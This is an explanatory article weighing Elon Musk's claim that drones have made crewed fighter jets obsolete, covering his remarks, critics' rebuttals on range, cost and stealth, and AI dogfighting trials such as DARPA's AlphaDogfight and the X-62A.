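# Elon Musk's claim that drones have made crewed fighter jets obsolete

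## What Musk said, and the case for it

On 28 February 2020 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, told an audience of US Air Force officers and defense-industry staff that the fighter jet era had passed. In November 2024 he wrote that fighters with pilots were already obsolete. A crewed fighter is a jet with a pilot on board, built to fight other aircraft and usually to strike ground targets as well. A drone is any aircraft without a person on board, from a quadcopter that fits in a backpack to a jet. Musk has used the word for most of that range, so people who argue about his claim sometimes have different aircraft in mind.

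### The interview in Orlando

The first remark came at the Air Force Association's Air Warfare Symposium in Orlando, Florida. Lt. Gen. John Thompson, who then led the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, interviewed Musk on stage for about an hour, mostly about rockets. Thompson asked whether he had any ideas for revolutionizing aerial combat. Musk replied that "locally autonomous drone warfare is where it's at, where the future will be," according to Valerie Insinna's Air Force Times article *SpaceX’s founder tells US Air Force the era of fighter jets is ending*. After an ellipsis, her quotation resumes with the line that made the news, which Musk said twice: "Yeah, the fighter jet era has passed. It's drones." There were murmurs and some laughter, and Thompson steered the conversation back to the early days of SpaceX.

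Tyler Rogoway's *Elon Musk Says Era Of Fighter Jet Is Over*, in TWZ, has the fullest version of the answer. Musk said he could hardly believe he was saying this, because it was dangerous, but that it was simply what would happen. Drones would be autonomous "locally", yet people should "retain the authority to damage or destroy anything that isn't an autonomous drone." He then said that the fighter jet era had passed. The shortened version leaves out the limit he put on autonomy, that machines might fight other machines on their own but a person should approve any other strike.

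Reporters also disagree about the order of Musk's remarks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘The Fighter Jet Era Has Passed’* (2020) opens with the line about fighters, then describes a silence and a rolling murmur before Musk adds the part about autonomous drones. Insinna and Rogoway both put the drones first. Their order is probably right, because their accounts are close to transcripts, while the magazine was telling a story that works better with the shock at the start. In their order, the remark about fighters is a conclusion from a forecast about drones. *Elon Musk*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's report from the conference, gives a milder paraphrase, saying he believed that traditional crewed fighters would "fade in importance".

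Musk also said on stage that the Joint Strike Fighter, the program that produced the F-35, should have a competitor, because a single provider was bad for the customer. Later that day he wrote on Twitter that the competitor should be "a drone fighter plane that's remote controlled by a human", with autonomy augmenting its maneuvers, and that "the F-35 would have no chance against it."

That is a different machine from the one he had described to Thompson. In the tweet, a person flies the aircraft remotely and software only helps with the maneuvering. The pilot's commands and the aircraft's camera and radar pictures travel over a datalink, a radio connection that an enemy can jam and that adds a delay over long distances. In "locally autonomous" warfare, software on the aircraft does the flying and fighting without a person steering, and the datalink carries little beyond the human decision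 to strike. If an enemy jammed the link, the remote-controlled fighter would lose its pilot, while the autonomous one could carry on, at least against other drones, provided that its software could fight. The first aircraft needs a secure radio link and the second needs trustworthy combat software, which are separate engineering problems.

Neither machine resembled the large drones the Air Force was flying at the time. The MQ-9 Reaper is a slow, reusable aircraft for surveillance and strikes, and the RQ-4 Global Hawk is a high-flying surveillance aircraft. Both followed preprogrammed paths and relied on human operators for strikes, takeoff and landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

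### The posts of late 2024

When Musk returned to the subject, President-elect Donald Trump had picked him to co-lead the Department of Government Efficiency, an advisory group charged with cutting federal spending. The F-35 was an obvious target. It is a stealth fighter, meaning that its shape and materials shorten the range at which radar can detect it. Lockheed Martin builds it in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and sells it to allies. *Elon Musk fires more shots at manned fighter jets* (Ma, 2024) reports that the Pentagon awarded the contract in 2001 and planned to buy about 2,400 of the jets. The Pentagon estimated that developing, buying, flying and maintaining them, possibly until 2088, would cost $1.8 trillion, more than any other weapons program.

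On Sunday, 24 November 2024, Musk posted: "Meanwhile, some idiots are still building manned fighter jets like the F-35," with a video of hundreds of small drones hovering in formation. Dougherty (2024) reported in *Elon Musk rubbishes F-35 as 'obsolete' in drone age* that the drones were Chinese. Ma reported that in further posts that day, Musk insulted the F-35's design, described drones as a more efficient way to deliver munitions and played down stealth.

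Sandboxx News' *Is Elon Musk right saying that fighter jets have become obsolete?* quotes what appear to be two of those posts but does not date them. In one, Musk called crewed fighters "an inefficient way to extend the range of missiles or drop bombs" and added that a reusable drone could do the job "without all the overhead of a human pilot." In the other, he wrote that shooting down fighters, including stealth ones, was "laughably easy" and cited the war in Ukraine as proof. Ma's paraphrases match both in substance, so the posts probably date from 24 November.

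Musk's most quoted post followed on Monday, 25 November. "The F-35 design was broken at the requirements level," he wrote, because the aircraft had to be "too many things to too many people". He said this made it a jack of all trades and master of none, and that "success was never in the set of possible outcomes." He then wrote that "Manned fighter jets are obsolete in the age of drones anyway," a claim that AFP's *Trump ally Musk calls for US to replace fighter jets with drones* (2024) put at the top of its story. He added that flying them would only get pilots killed. The word "anyway" separates his complaint about the F-35, whose designers had to satisfy three services at once, from a broader one that would apply even to a perfect crewed fighter.

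Musk repeated the claim through the end of the year. The Droning Company's *Elon Musk Bullish on Combat Drones* (2024), a post on a drone-industry site, quotes him as writing in November that "future wars are all about drones & hypersonic missiles" and that crewed fighters would "be destroyed very quickly". According to the same post, he wrote on 26 December that America needed large numbers of long-range drones in the air, on the water and under it, along with hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. "Anything manned will die very fast in a drone war," he added. By then he had extended the claim from fighters to ships and submarines, and had given missiles part of the role he earlier gave to drones.

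### Four claims and several kinds of drone

Taken together, the speech, the tweet and the posts contain four claims:

1. The F-35 is a badly designed aircraft.
2. An uncrewed fighter would beat it.
3. Crewed fighters will become obsolete.
4. Crewed fighters are obsolete already.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the rest, except that if crewed fighters are already obsolete, the forecast has come true. If the F-35 is badly designed, the remedy might be a better crewed jet. Musk's prediction that a drone would beat the F-35 was about a drone he wanted somebody to build, and winning a duel is only part of a fighter's work. The forecast that crewed fighters will become obsolete has no date, so no single war or test can refute it. In one answer in 2020, Musk used both the future and the past tense, saying where the future "will be" and that an era "has passed".

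The claim that crewed fighters are already obsolete is the hardest to prove. It requires showing that an air force could do their work today with something else, at a cost and risk it could accept. Showing that fighters are vulnerable or expensive is not enough, because a weapon can be both and still be necessary.

That something else would depend on the kind of drone. The machines in Musk's video were small quadcopters, which fly low and over short distances. A one-way attack drone, such as Iran's Shahed, is cheap and can fly very far, but it is destroyed when it hits its target, as a missile is. The Reaper returns after a mission but is slow. A collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, is a jet-powered, partly autonomous US drone designed to fly with crewed fighters, so an air force that buys it as intended will still buy crewed fighters. Only the remote-controlled fighter of the 2020 tweet,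 or an autonomous version of it, would replace the F-35 outright.

### The strongest case for Musk's view

Musk has argued mostly in slogans, but there is a serious argument behind them. An air force that loses a crewed fighter may also lose a pilot who took years to train, and it may have to send a rescue force into the same defenses or see the enemy parade the pilot as a prisoner. Commanders can therefore send drones on missions that they would refuse to order a pilot to fly. The "overhead" that Musk mentioned also includes training as well as the cockpit. Pilots must fly constantly in peacetime to keep their skills, which uses up fuel, spare parts and airframe life, whereas a drone could in principle sit in storage until a war.

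A fighter without a pilot also needs no canopy, ejection seat, oxygen supply or displays, and it can be built to turn harder. A trained pilot in a pressure suit can withstand about nine times the force of gravity, and only briefly. Missiles turn several times harder than that. An uncrewed fighter would not match a missile, because a stronger airframe is heavier, but its designers could set the limit on engineering grounds.

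Musk's phrase about extending the range of missiles likens the fighter to a reusable first stage, which carries a weapon part of the way and then returns for another. Whether that is efficient depends on how often the fighter is lost. Suppose a fighter costs $100 million. If the enemy shoots down one fighter in every 10,000 flights, losses add a trivial $10,000 to the cost of each flight. If the enemy shoots down one in every 100, they add $1 million, not counting the loss of the pilot. A $20 million drone shot down at that same rate would add only $200,000 per flight. Even if the enemy shot it down five times as often, its losses would cost no more than the fighter's. Musk's case is therefore strongest where air defenses are deadly. It also assumes that a much cheaper drone can do the same job, which several of his critics dispute.

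Industry can clearly build small, cheap aircraft in large numbers. Max Boot reports in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Ukraine plans to build seven million drones in 2026. The entire US military fielded sixteen thousand, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants three hundred thousand by 2027. Production on Ukraine's scale is possible because most of the drones are small and simple, so it doesn't show what a drone with a fighter's range, radar and weapons would cost.

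The F-35's main protection against being shot down is stealth. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's apparent size on radar. Shrinking that apparent size ten-thousandfold therefore cuts the detection range only tenfold, so a radar that detects an ordinary jet at 200 miles detects the stealthy one at 20. That is still an enormous advantage, but it holds only against radar, and mainly against the frequencies the aircraft was designed to evade. Infrared sensors can detect heat from the engine and skin, and ordinary cameras can see the aircraft in clear air. Each camera has a short range and cannot see through cloud, but thousands of cheap ones, with software to compare their pictures, might cover a front line.

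If that worked, much of what buyers pay for in an F-35 would lose its value. But the same cameras would also detect a stealthy drone, so better sensors help Musk's case only if the drone is cheap enough to lose. This part of the argument therefore depends on the arithmetic above.

Some specialists agreed with much of this. Rogoway wrote in TWZ that the fighter jet era was "at the very least, in its twilight" and that the Air Force had been frustratingly slow to accept it. Days after the speech, Gen. Mike Holmes, who led Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's fighters, asked whether he should replace all his older F-16s with F-35s or "start cutting in something else, like Elon talked about", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Holmes said the best course for the time being was to keep replacing fighters with fighters.

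Boot has made the most careful recent argument on Musk's side, and it is about budgets. Writing after the first months of the US and Israeli war with Iran, he concluded that reliance on expensive crewed platforms "is becoming an anachronism in the age of drone warfare". He wants the United States to spend substantially more on drones and less on F-35s, tanks and surface ships. He does not say that crewed jets are already obsolete or that the country should stop buying them, so someone can follow his advice in full and still believe that it will need several hundred crewed fighters for decades.

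Boot's best-known numbers compare the cost of attacking drones with that of ground-launched interceptors. Iran fired thousands of Shaheds, the most common of which costs about $35,000 and flies up to 1,500 miles. In the first 16 days, the United States and its partners launched more than 1,700 Patriot missiles, some of them at Iranian missiles rather than drones. At $3.4 million each, the Patriots cost almost $6 billion. Each one costs about 97 times as much as a Shahed, which is ruinous for the defender, but the comparison doesn't include fighters or show what a drone that could do a fighter's job would cost. Boot's proposed remedy also concerns air defense. He recommends Ukrainian interceptor drones, which cost as little as $1,000 and would let the defender spend less than the attacker. His essay bears more directly on fighters when it briefly mentions that Iranian attacks damaged or destroyed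 US aircraft on the ground, where even jets that can survive in the air are vulnerable.

### From critic to adviser

Musk was once more cautious about autonomous weapons. In July 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, organized the letter. Musk still showed some of that caution in his Orlando answer, when he called autonomous drone warfare dangerous and wanted a person to approve most strikes.

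Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI had entered a secretive contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The reporters called it a departure for Musk, who had argued against making "new tools for killing people." According to DigiBanglaTech's *Pentagon Project Pits AI-Powered Drone Swarms Against Limits* (2026), which relays reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, the Pentagon announced the $100 million contest in January 2026 and gave the teams six months to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for several drones at once. A swarm that flies itself on a commander's spoken orders is close to the local autonomy that Musk described in 2020.

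On 30 September 2026, in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of the future of warfare. Musk directs it with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. It is Musk's first official role advising the administration since his public quarrel with Trump in 2025, according to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026). The three have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, to identify the weapons and technologies that US forces will need and to propose ways to develop and field them. *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America's future wars* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has promised a public report with a classified annex, and that Hegseth's memo lists autonomy and robotics among the fields that will change how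 wars are fought.

In the same speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon plans to establish by 1 October 2027. It will be a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have its own budget and purchasing powers. Hegseth's explanation of the command is in tension with Musk's view. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) quotes him comparing expensive high-end weapons to bolts of lightning and masses of cheap drones to steady wind and rain, and saying that the military needs both.

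Turse's article in The Intercept on 8 October mainly attacks the two initiatives. He argues that Meridian puts defense contractors and technology magnates in charge of planning the military's future and so produces "innumerable conflicts of interest". A former Pentagon official told him to "expect a fiasco financially" from the new command. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, an NPR report by McQue and Bowman (2026), makes the narrower point that SpaceX and Anduril could profit from what the study recommends. In *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*, the columnist Paul Waldman (2026) grants that giant programs like the F-35 cause problems and that drones will be important, but objects that the direction Luckey favors suits his own business.

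When Hegseth announced the study, he described the same people, "innovators and technologists", as an advantage that America's adversaries lack, and said the project was not meant to produce new strategies or policies. But a list of weapons to develop is worth a great deal to the companies that make them. Anduril, as Demarest notes, already sells the Pentagon jammers, interceptors and "robo-wingmen", drones of the CCA type that accompany crewed fighters, and SpaceX launches the Pentagon's satellites. When Musk spoke in Orlando in 2020, SpaceX was selling launches to the Air Force and the swarm contest was six years away, so a stake in drone contracts is a poor explanation for what he said, but a better reason for caution about the report due in January.

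## The rebuttals from analysts, officers and aviation writers

Critics replied to Musk in two periods, the days after his Orlando speech in February 2020 and the weeks after his posts in November 2024. They rejected his claim that crewed fighters are obsolete, but most granted that drones will matter a great deal. Several agreed that the F-35 has serious problems, while a few defended it outright.

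### Quadcopters and cruise missiles

Musk's video of hovering quadcopters was the easiest part of his argument to rebut. In a newsletter soon after the posts, the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia called it "daft" to think that a swarm of "very short-range toys" would replace the piloted fighter. He imagined Russian bombers coming in over the Bering Sea and an order to "Scramble the quadcopters!" Alex Hollings of Sandboxx News also objected to their short range, writing that even in good conditions, small quadcopters have to be launched within 20 to 30 miles of the target. An aircraft could carry them there, he argued, but it could instead fire a missile built to destroy air defenses, from more than 100 miles away, and nobody would have to replace hundreds of quadcopters after each mission.

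Musk's best answer is that the video was only an illustration. In a follow-up post he wrote of "a reusable drone", which is a different machine from those in the video. But EurAsian Times' *Musk Again Attacks F-35 Fighters* quotes a later post in which he wrote that "cheap drone swarms" would destroy crewed aircraft instantly. A quadcopter cannot catch a jet in flight. It can wreck a parked jet, but uncrewed jets are just as vulnerable on the ground.

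David Deptula (2026), in *The Enduring Primacy of Air Superiority in Modern Warfare*, blames part of the confusion on vocabulary. Deptula is a retired Air Force lieutenant general and dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank. He complains that people use "drone" for hobbyist toys, military aircraft, cruise missiles and munitions. He would call a quadcopter with an explosive charge a precision-guided munition, and a one-way attack drone a cruise missile with a propeller.

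Deptula is right that much of what people call drone warfare is missile warfare at a lower price. But if cheap cruise missiles can destroy targets that fighters used to bomb, fighters are no longer needed for part of their role, whatever the missiles are called. Deptula himself writes that Ukraine uses them as a substitute for aircraft that would otherwise fly into Russia.

### Why range costs money

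If Musk means a large, reusable drone, Aboulafia's more serious objection is that it would not stay cheap. Combat aircraft need to carry weapons and above all to fly far, especially in the Pacific, where the US base on Guam is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan. More range requires more fuel, which requires a bigger airframe and engine. The aircraft soon becomes too expensive to lose, so its buyer adds electronic equipment to protect it. It also needs its own sensors, at least until somebody can guarantee an encrypted datalink without delay. With all this added, Aboulafia argues, the pilot accounts for a tiny part of the cost and is a kind of insurance against losing the aircraft or having the enemy capture it. He thinks CCAs show great promise but expects the same rise in cost to threaten them as air forces ask for more range.

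History also supports the case against Musk's claim. In the 1930s many people in Britain believed there was little point in fighters because the bomber would always get through. In 1957 a British government white paper declared that missiles would make the English Electric Lightning the last crewed fighter the country needed. In 2000 the US Congress set out to make a third of the deep-strike fleet uncrewed, but by Aboulafia's count the share was zero nearly 25 years later.

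Hollings also cited the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that the Air Force long intended to replace the crewed U-2. He wrote that more than two decades after the drone entered service, it was often still cheaper to put a pilot in a space suit and send up the U-2, although the cost ratio had moved in the drone's favor. During any transition, an air force also has to pay for both fleets, each with its own training, spare parts and maintenance crews.

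This is a good argument against expecting quick savings, but a weaker one about the long run. Aboulafia counts the cost of building the aircraft but leaves out the cost of keeping pilots trained. A drone that a commander is willing to lose can also do without some of the protective equipment that makes it expensive. Hollings concedes that drones will eventually be cheaper to build, buy and operate. A run of failed forecasts is a reason to distrust predicted dates, but it doesn't show that the next technology will fail too. A drone with good enough software could search for a bomber, inspect it and return home, which the missiles of 1957 could not do.

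### What existing drones lack

Musk's claim is about the present, so it depends on what existing drones can do. In *Elon Musk Says Human-Piloted Fighter Jets like the F-35 Are Obsolete* (Pickrell, Epstein and Jankowicz, 2024), Stacie Pettyjohn said that most of the drones the Pentagon was buying to increase its numbers "lack the range, survivability, and payload capacity" of crewed jets. Pettyjohn directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. These drones are limited because the Pentagon wants them to be cheap enough to buy in bulk. Her statement doesn't address what an expensive uncrewed fighter could do.

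Christian Orr's comparison in The National Interest's *Elon Musk Is Wrong* (2024) is less useful. He uses an earlier article's figures for the Reaper drone, which cruises at no more than 276 miles per hour and can turn at only twice the force of gravity. The Reaper was not designed as a fighter, and Musk had not proposed it as one. Sandboxx News' *Here's why Elon Musk is wrong about fighter jets*, an earlier reply to Musk, had conceded that an advanced drone could outmaneuver a crewed jet.

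Airforce Technology, a trade site, objected that an enemy can jam a drone or trace its signal back to its operator. The site also noted that Ukraine had shot down many drones with the Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun that entered service in the 1970s. Such guns threaten slow, low-flying drones, so their success is little evidence of how a jet would fare. Musk's answer to jamming is the "locally autonomous" drone, whose performance is limited by its onboard software.

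### Judgment when information is missing

Gen. Mike Holmes, then head of Air Combat Command, argued that people still have a role in combat when information is uncertain. Pawlyk (2020), in *Air Force Generals to Elon Musk*, reported his remarks to a defense conference on 4 March 2020, five days after Musk spoke. Holmes said AI had done very well at complicated games, but in those games "they know 100% of the information." Chess and Go players see the whole board, while a fighter pilot may not know how many enemies are nearby, whether a radar blip is a decoy, or whether the aircraft ahead is hostile.

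Holmes understated what AI could already do. In 2019 one program beat professionals at six-player poker and another reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a war game that hides most of the map from each player. His objection is harder to dismiss if it rests on how such programs train. Poker and StarCraft have fixed rules, and a program can practice them millions of times. But an air force has to guess at its enemy's equipment and tactics, so a program trained in its simulator may learn the wrong lessons.

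Holmes said that the person might sit in a fighter or in "the command-and-control center", so the argument does not require a cockpit. He also gave Musk the benefit of the doubt as somebody thinking about what comes next, and he had left open whether something other than the F-35 should replace his older F-16s. He answered "yes" when asked, in effect, whether the future was crewed or uncrewed.

Douglas Birkey, the Mitchell Institute's executive director, was less accommodating in *Sorry, Elon, fighter pilots will fly and fight for a long time*, an op-ed published in Defense News within days of the speech. He wrote that few people can master a fighter pilot's job and that those who do must train almost daily. He contrasted this with Tesla's driver-assistance software, which had been involved in three crashes at the end of 2019 even though cars move in two dimensions and follow traffic laws.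 He called existing autonomy "a far cry" from what a dogfight demands.

The comparison with cars is weaker than it sounds. A self-driving car must avoid killing strangers on crowded streets for years, while a dogfight takes place in nearly empty air, ends in minutes and depends heavily on geometry and fast reactions, at which computers excel. Birkey argues more convincingly that air forces shouldn't trust software to tell friend from foe and kill without human approval. Musk had taken the same position on stage about strikes against people.

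Arthur Holland Michel, co-director of Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, made the most specific forecast of 2020, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that autonomous resupply might be possible within five years but that dogfighting would come long after that because it is so complicated. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat a human in every round of a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Fortune, that an AI-controlled fighter had flown a dogfight against a human pilot with the Air Force secretary on board. Holland Michel's timetable was wrong, and Birkey's "far cry" now looks less accurate than it did.

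Holmes's doubt about missing information has held up better. Lt. Col. Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot, examined the simulated contest in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a journal article from the NATO-linked Joint Air Power Competence Centre. The organizers had given the software exact data on its opponent's flight, while the human had to judge it by eye. The AI also ran on a rack of computers and servers too large for a fighter. Ichaso therefore treated the result as strong evidence about maneuvering but weak evidence about the earlier stages of a fight, when a pilot has to find the enemy and make sense of imperfect sensors.

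Hollings argued in 2024 that AI could not reason well enough for the job. He cited a paper in which Apple researchers found that irrelevant details in a question could cut language models' scores on mathematical word problems by up to 65%. Language models have become much better at mathematics since then. They also differ from the software that won the dogfights, which learned by trial and error in simulators. Hollings had stronger evidence from the Air Force's own experiments, in which each AI program could perform only some of a fighter's tasks. A program that could fight other aircraft couldn't attack ground targets or land, so a person in the cockpit had to switch between programs.

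### Why detecting a stealth jet is not enough

Musk's claim that shooting down stealth fighters is "laughably easy" rested on cameras. According to Airforce Technology, he wrote that "elementary AI with low light sensitivity cameras" could overcome stealth. Detection is only the beginning, however. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Kill Chain & the EW Framework*, a lesson for cadets, divides the shooting down of an aircraft into five steps:

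1. Detect: a sensor registers that something is there.
2. Track: repeated detections give its position, height, speed and heading.
3. Identify: the defenders decide whether it is hostile.
4. Engage: they assign a weapon and launch it.
5. Kill: the weapon arrives and explodes close enough to do damage.

If the defenders fail at any step, the aircraft survives. Different radars handle different steps, and the ones that reach farthest are the least precise. An early-warning radar gives an aircraft's distance and direction but not its height. A fire-control radar's narrow beam can follow an aircraft precisely enough to guide a missile, but over a much shorter distance. For the last 20 kilometers or so, the missile may rely on a small radar in its own nose.

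Stealth shortens every one of these distances. Since detection range depends on a fourth root, an aircraft that reflects a thousandth as much as an older fighter can come within about 18% of the usual distance (0.001^¼ ≈ 0.178) before the radar detects it. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *IADS Radar Taxonomy* applies this to a B-21 bomber, with illustrative ranges:

| Radar | What it contributes | Range against an older fighter | Range against a stealth aircraft |
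|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Detection | 700 km | 125 km |
| Acquisition | Track with height | 470 km | 84 km |
| Fire control | Guiding the missile | 150 km | 27 km |

An aircraft flying at 900 kilometers per hour covers those last 27 kilometers in 108 seconds. In that time the crew must lock on, decide and fire, and the missile must reach its target. A pilot who knows where the radar is can also fly around it, or release a weapon from outside its range.

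The table assumes that an aircraft is equally stealthy against every radar, but real aircraft are not. *The Radar Game*, a study of stealth, explains that very low-frequency radars may often detect stealth aircraft, but that designers gain a lot by concentrating on the higher frequencies that fire-control radars use. A defender may therefore know that an F-35 is in the area but be unable to aim at it. Deptula made this point to the website Warrior Maven, in an interview that PJ Media reposted. He said that a large ground radar has to hand its target over to a much smaller one on an interceptor or missile, and that the smaller radar must then hold a continuous lock.

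Engineers can narrow that gap. A post on a University of Plymouth blog describes how better signal processing might let a low-frequency radar send a missile to roughly the right place, where the missile's own guidance and a large warhead would make up for the imprecision. Cameras might help too. One camera gives only a direction, but images of the same aircraft from two or more cameras can be used to calculate its position, and an infrared seeker can then guide a missile to it. Airforce Technology dismissed Musk's idea by comparing a stealth jet to a snow leopard, which is visible but hard to spot. The comparison is a fair reply to "laughably easy", but it doesn't show that cameras can't find a stealth jet.

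An incident over Iran suggests that air defenses can hit a stealth jet. On 19 March 2026 ground fire struck an American F-35, which made an emergency landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF F-35 Lands After Taking Fire Over Iran; Pilot Stable*. Iran has air defenses that use passive infrared sensors, which emit no signal that could warn the pilot. FLYING reported that Iranian footage pointed to such a system, although TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* (2026) could not verify the video. TWZ knew of no earlier confirmed hit by Iranian air defenses on a US aircraft in that war, then almost three weeks old, which suggests that stealth jets are vulnerable but hard to hit.

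Ukraine, which Musk offered as proof, is a poor test of stealth because no F-35 has fought there. Hollings pointed out that both sides relied largely on old Soviet designs and that Ukraine's MiG-29s and Su-27s, which have no stealth, were still flying combat missions almost three years into the war. He added that if air defense were as simple as Musk suggests, Russia could have gained control of the sky.

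### What control of the air is for

Birkey and Deptula both think Musk misses what fighters are for. A fighter's central task is air superiority, which means enough control of the air to operate without prohibitive interference from the enemy. As examples, Birkey cites Britain, which its fighter pilots saved in 1940, and Germany, which could no longer defend its skies in 1945. Deptula's 2026 article develops the argument most fully. A footnote in it cites Pickrell and colleagues' story on Musk as an example of technologists' doubts about the need for advanced fighters.

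Deptula says Ukraine's use of drones was an emergency measure that some people mistake for a model. Ukraine lacked artillery, so it used explosive quadcopters. It lacked modern aircraft that could strike deep inside Russia, so it built cheap cruise missiles. His best evidence that drones were a second choice is that Kyiv kept asking for F-16s. Neither side gained control of the air, and the result was a war of attrition. Israel, with F-35s in the lead, gained control of the air over Iran in June 2025 and could then strike where it chose.

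Ukraine's requests show that it wanted fighters, but not that fighters were the better buy, because it was asking allies to donate them. A makeshift weapon can also turn out to be better value than the one it replaced. The contrast with Israel proves less than Deptula suggests, since Iran was much weaker in the air than Russia or Ukraine, and he himself blames Russia's failure on poor doctrine, training and leadership. He also writes that air superiority depends on the effect achieved and not on the type of aircraft. His article is therefore a strong defense of the mission, but whether the aircraft that performs it needs a pilot is a separate question.

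### The mixed force and the people who would sell it

Most of the critics recommend a mixture. Holland Michel foresaw in 2020 "a massively complex ecosystem of manned and unmanned systems", with drones scouting ahead, carrying weapons and swarming air defenses. Ichaso favored pilots with AI assistance, and Deptula wants drones integrated with crewed aircraft. People who favor a mixture can still disagree widely. In *Stealth isn’t Strategy* (2026), Jahara Matisek calls for a "dirty mix" of humans and robots, but he is much closer to Musk on the F-35. The United States plans to fly it until 2070, and Matisek expects it to become detectable and obsolete decades earlier. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Financial Times in *Musk’s attack on F-35s fuels debate over expensive fighter jets* (2024) that there was still debate in three next-generation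 fighter programs about whether their central aircraft should have a pilot at all. A mixed force is incompatible with the claim that crewed fighters are already obsolete, though it could easily be a stage on the way to their becoming obsolete.

Several of those who reject the claim that crewed fighters are obsolete accept much of Musk's criticism of the F-35. Aboulafia called the program "very far from perfect" and thought Musk might have useful things to say about its requirements if he studied them. AVweb's *Musk Chides ‘Idiots’ Who Back F-35 Stealth Fighter* said Musk had "plenty of company" and put the overrun at $180 billion. Hollings blamed some of the cost on immature technology, which forced Lockheed Martin to rework the aircraft, and warned that a rushed AI fighter would repeat the mistake. Ma reported that the Pentagon's testing chief found the jet's reliability and availability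 "below service expectations". Airforce Technology was one of the few to defend the basic design, arguing that one aircraft with several roles is flexible and cost-effective.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, has the most obvious interest in rebutting Musk. Its shares fell 3.75% on the Monday after his first posts, and a spokesperson called the F-35 "the most advanced, survivable, and connected fighter aircraft in the world". The company's longer reply, *Future Fighters*, says the country needs F-35s, uncrewed aircraft and AI together. It consists mostly of praise from generals and does not compare costs.

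The Mitchell Institute, where Birkey and Deptula work, is an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association, which hosted Musk's speech under its earlier name and publishes the magazine that covered it. Birkey used to be the association's director of government relations, as his op-ed disclosed. Mitchell Institute's *Our Supporters* lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX, the parent of the company that makes the F-35's engine. It also lists Anduril, General Atomics, Kratos and Shield AI, which sell drones or the software that flies them. These funders' interests differ, but nearly all would benefit from a bigger budget for both kinds of aircraft. CNAS, where Pettyjohn works, took $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute (2025). These ties don't refute the critics' arguments, which rest on ranges, payloads and radar physics that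 anyone can check, but they are a reason to be wary of how readily so many of the critics agree that the Air Force should buy both crewed aircraft and drones.

Apart from the insults and the dispute over quadcopters, Musk and his critics disagree on two points. He thinks an uncrewed aircraft can do a fighter's job at an acceptable price, while most of his critics think it cannot do so yet. He also thinks modern defenses will destroy crewed fighters too quickly for them to matter in a war, but Deptula and Birkey believe the outcome of wars still depends on crewed fighters.

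## Whether an uncrewed aircraft can do a fighter's job

Engineers began testing Musk's forecast within months of his speech. AI programs have since flown fighters in simulated and real dogfights, and jet-powered drones have fired air-to-air missiles. The trials began with maneuvering, which suits a computer best. They have slowly moved toward finding the enemy and deciding how to respond, the work that Gen. Holmes thought would keep people in air combat.

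### The simulated gunfight of 2020

DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials on 18–20 August 2020. Eight teams had written programs that each flew a simulated F-16, something the programs had struggled to do nine months earlier. The winner, Falco, came from a small company called Heron Systems. It then fought an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 flying hours, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, "Banger", and won all five fights (DARPA, 2020). Falco had learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, fighting billions of dogfights against 102 other programs in about five weeks.

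The contest was much simpler than real combat. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, each fight was one against one, with guns only. The "gun" was a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, and an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside it, so Falco never had to learn when to pull a trigger. Banger sat in a chair and didn't feel the forces of a hard turn. The organizers left out the training rules that forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or shooting from nearly head-on, and both sides routinely broke those limits. Banger said the rules had given him habits that the AI could exploit. No rule would forbid such shots in a war, but collisions would still be a danger, and a drone can take that risk more readily than a pilot can.

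DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the human pilot's headset displayed the enemy's range, closing speed and relative altitude, so that his information would match the AI's. Ichaso's objection that Falco received exact data while the human judged by eye is therefore a little unfair to the organizers. The pilot still had to read the display while flying, though, whereas Falco took in the numbers directly and adjusted its controls about ten times a second. DARPA's Tim Grayson told Aviation Week that dogfighting was "a closed-world problem" that suited AI, and that machines were still a long way from managing a battle.

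### The F-16 with an AI pilot

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that software can fly. DARPA and the Air Force first let AI programs control it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it dogfought an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which must be their combined closing speed. The safety pilots aboard never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that this time the AI also kept to the training rules.

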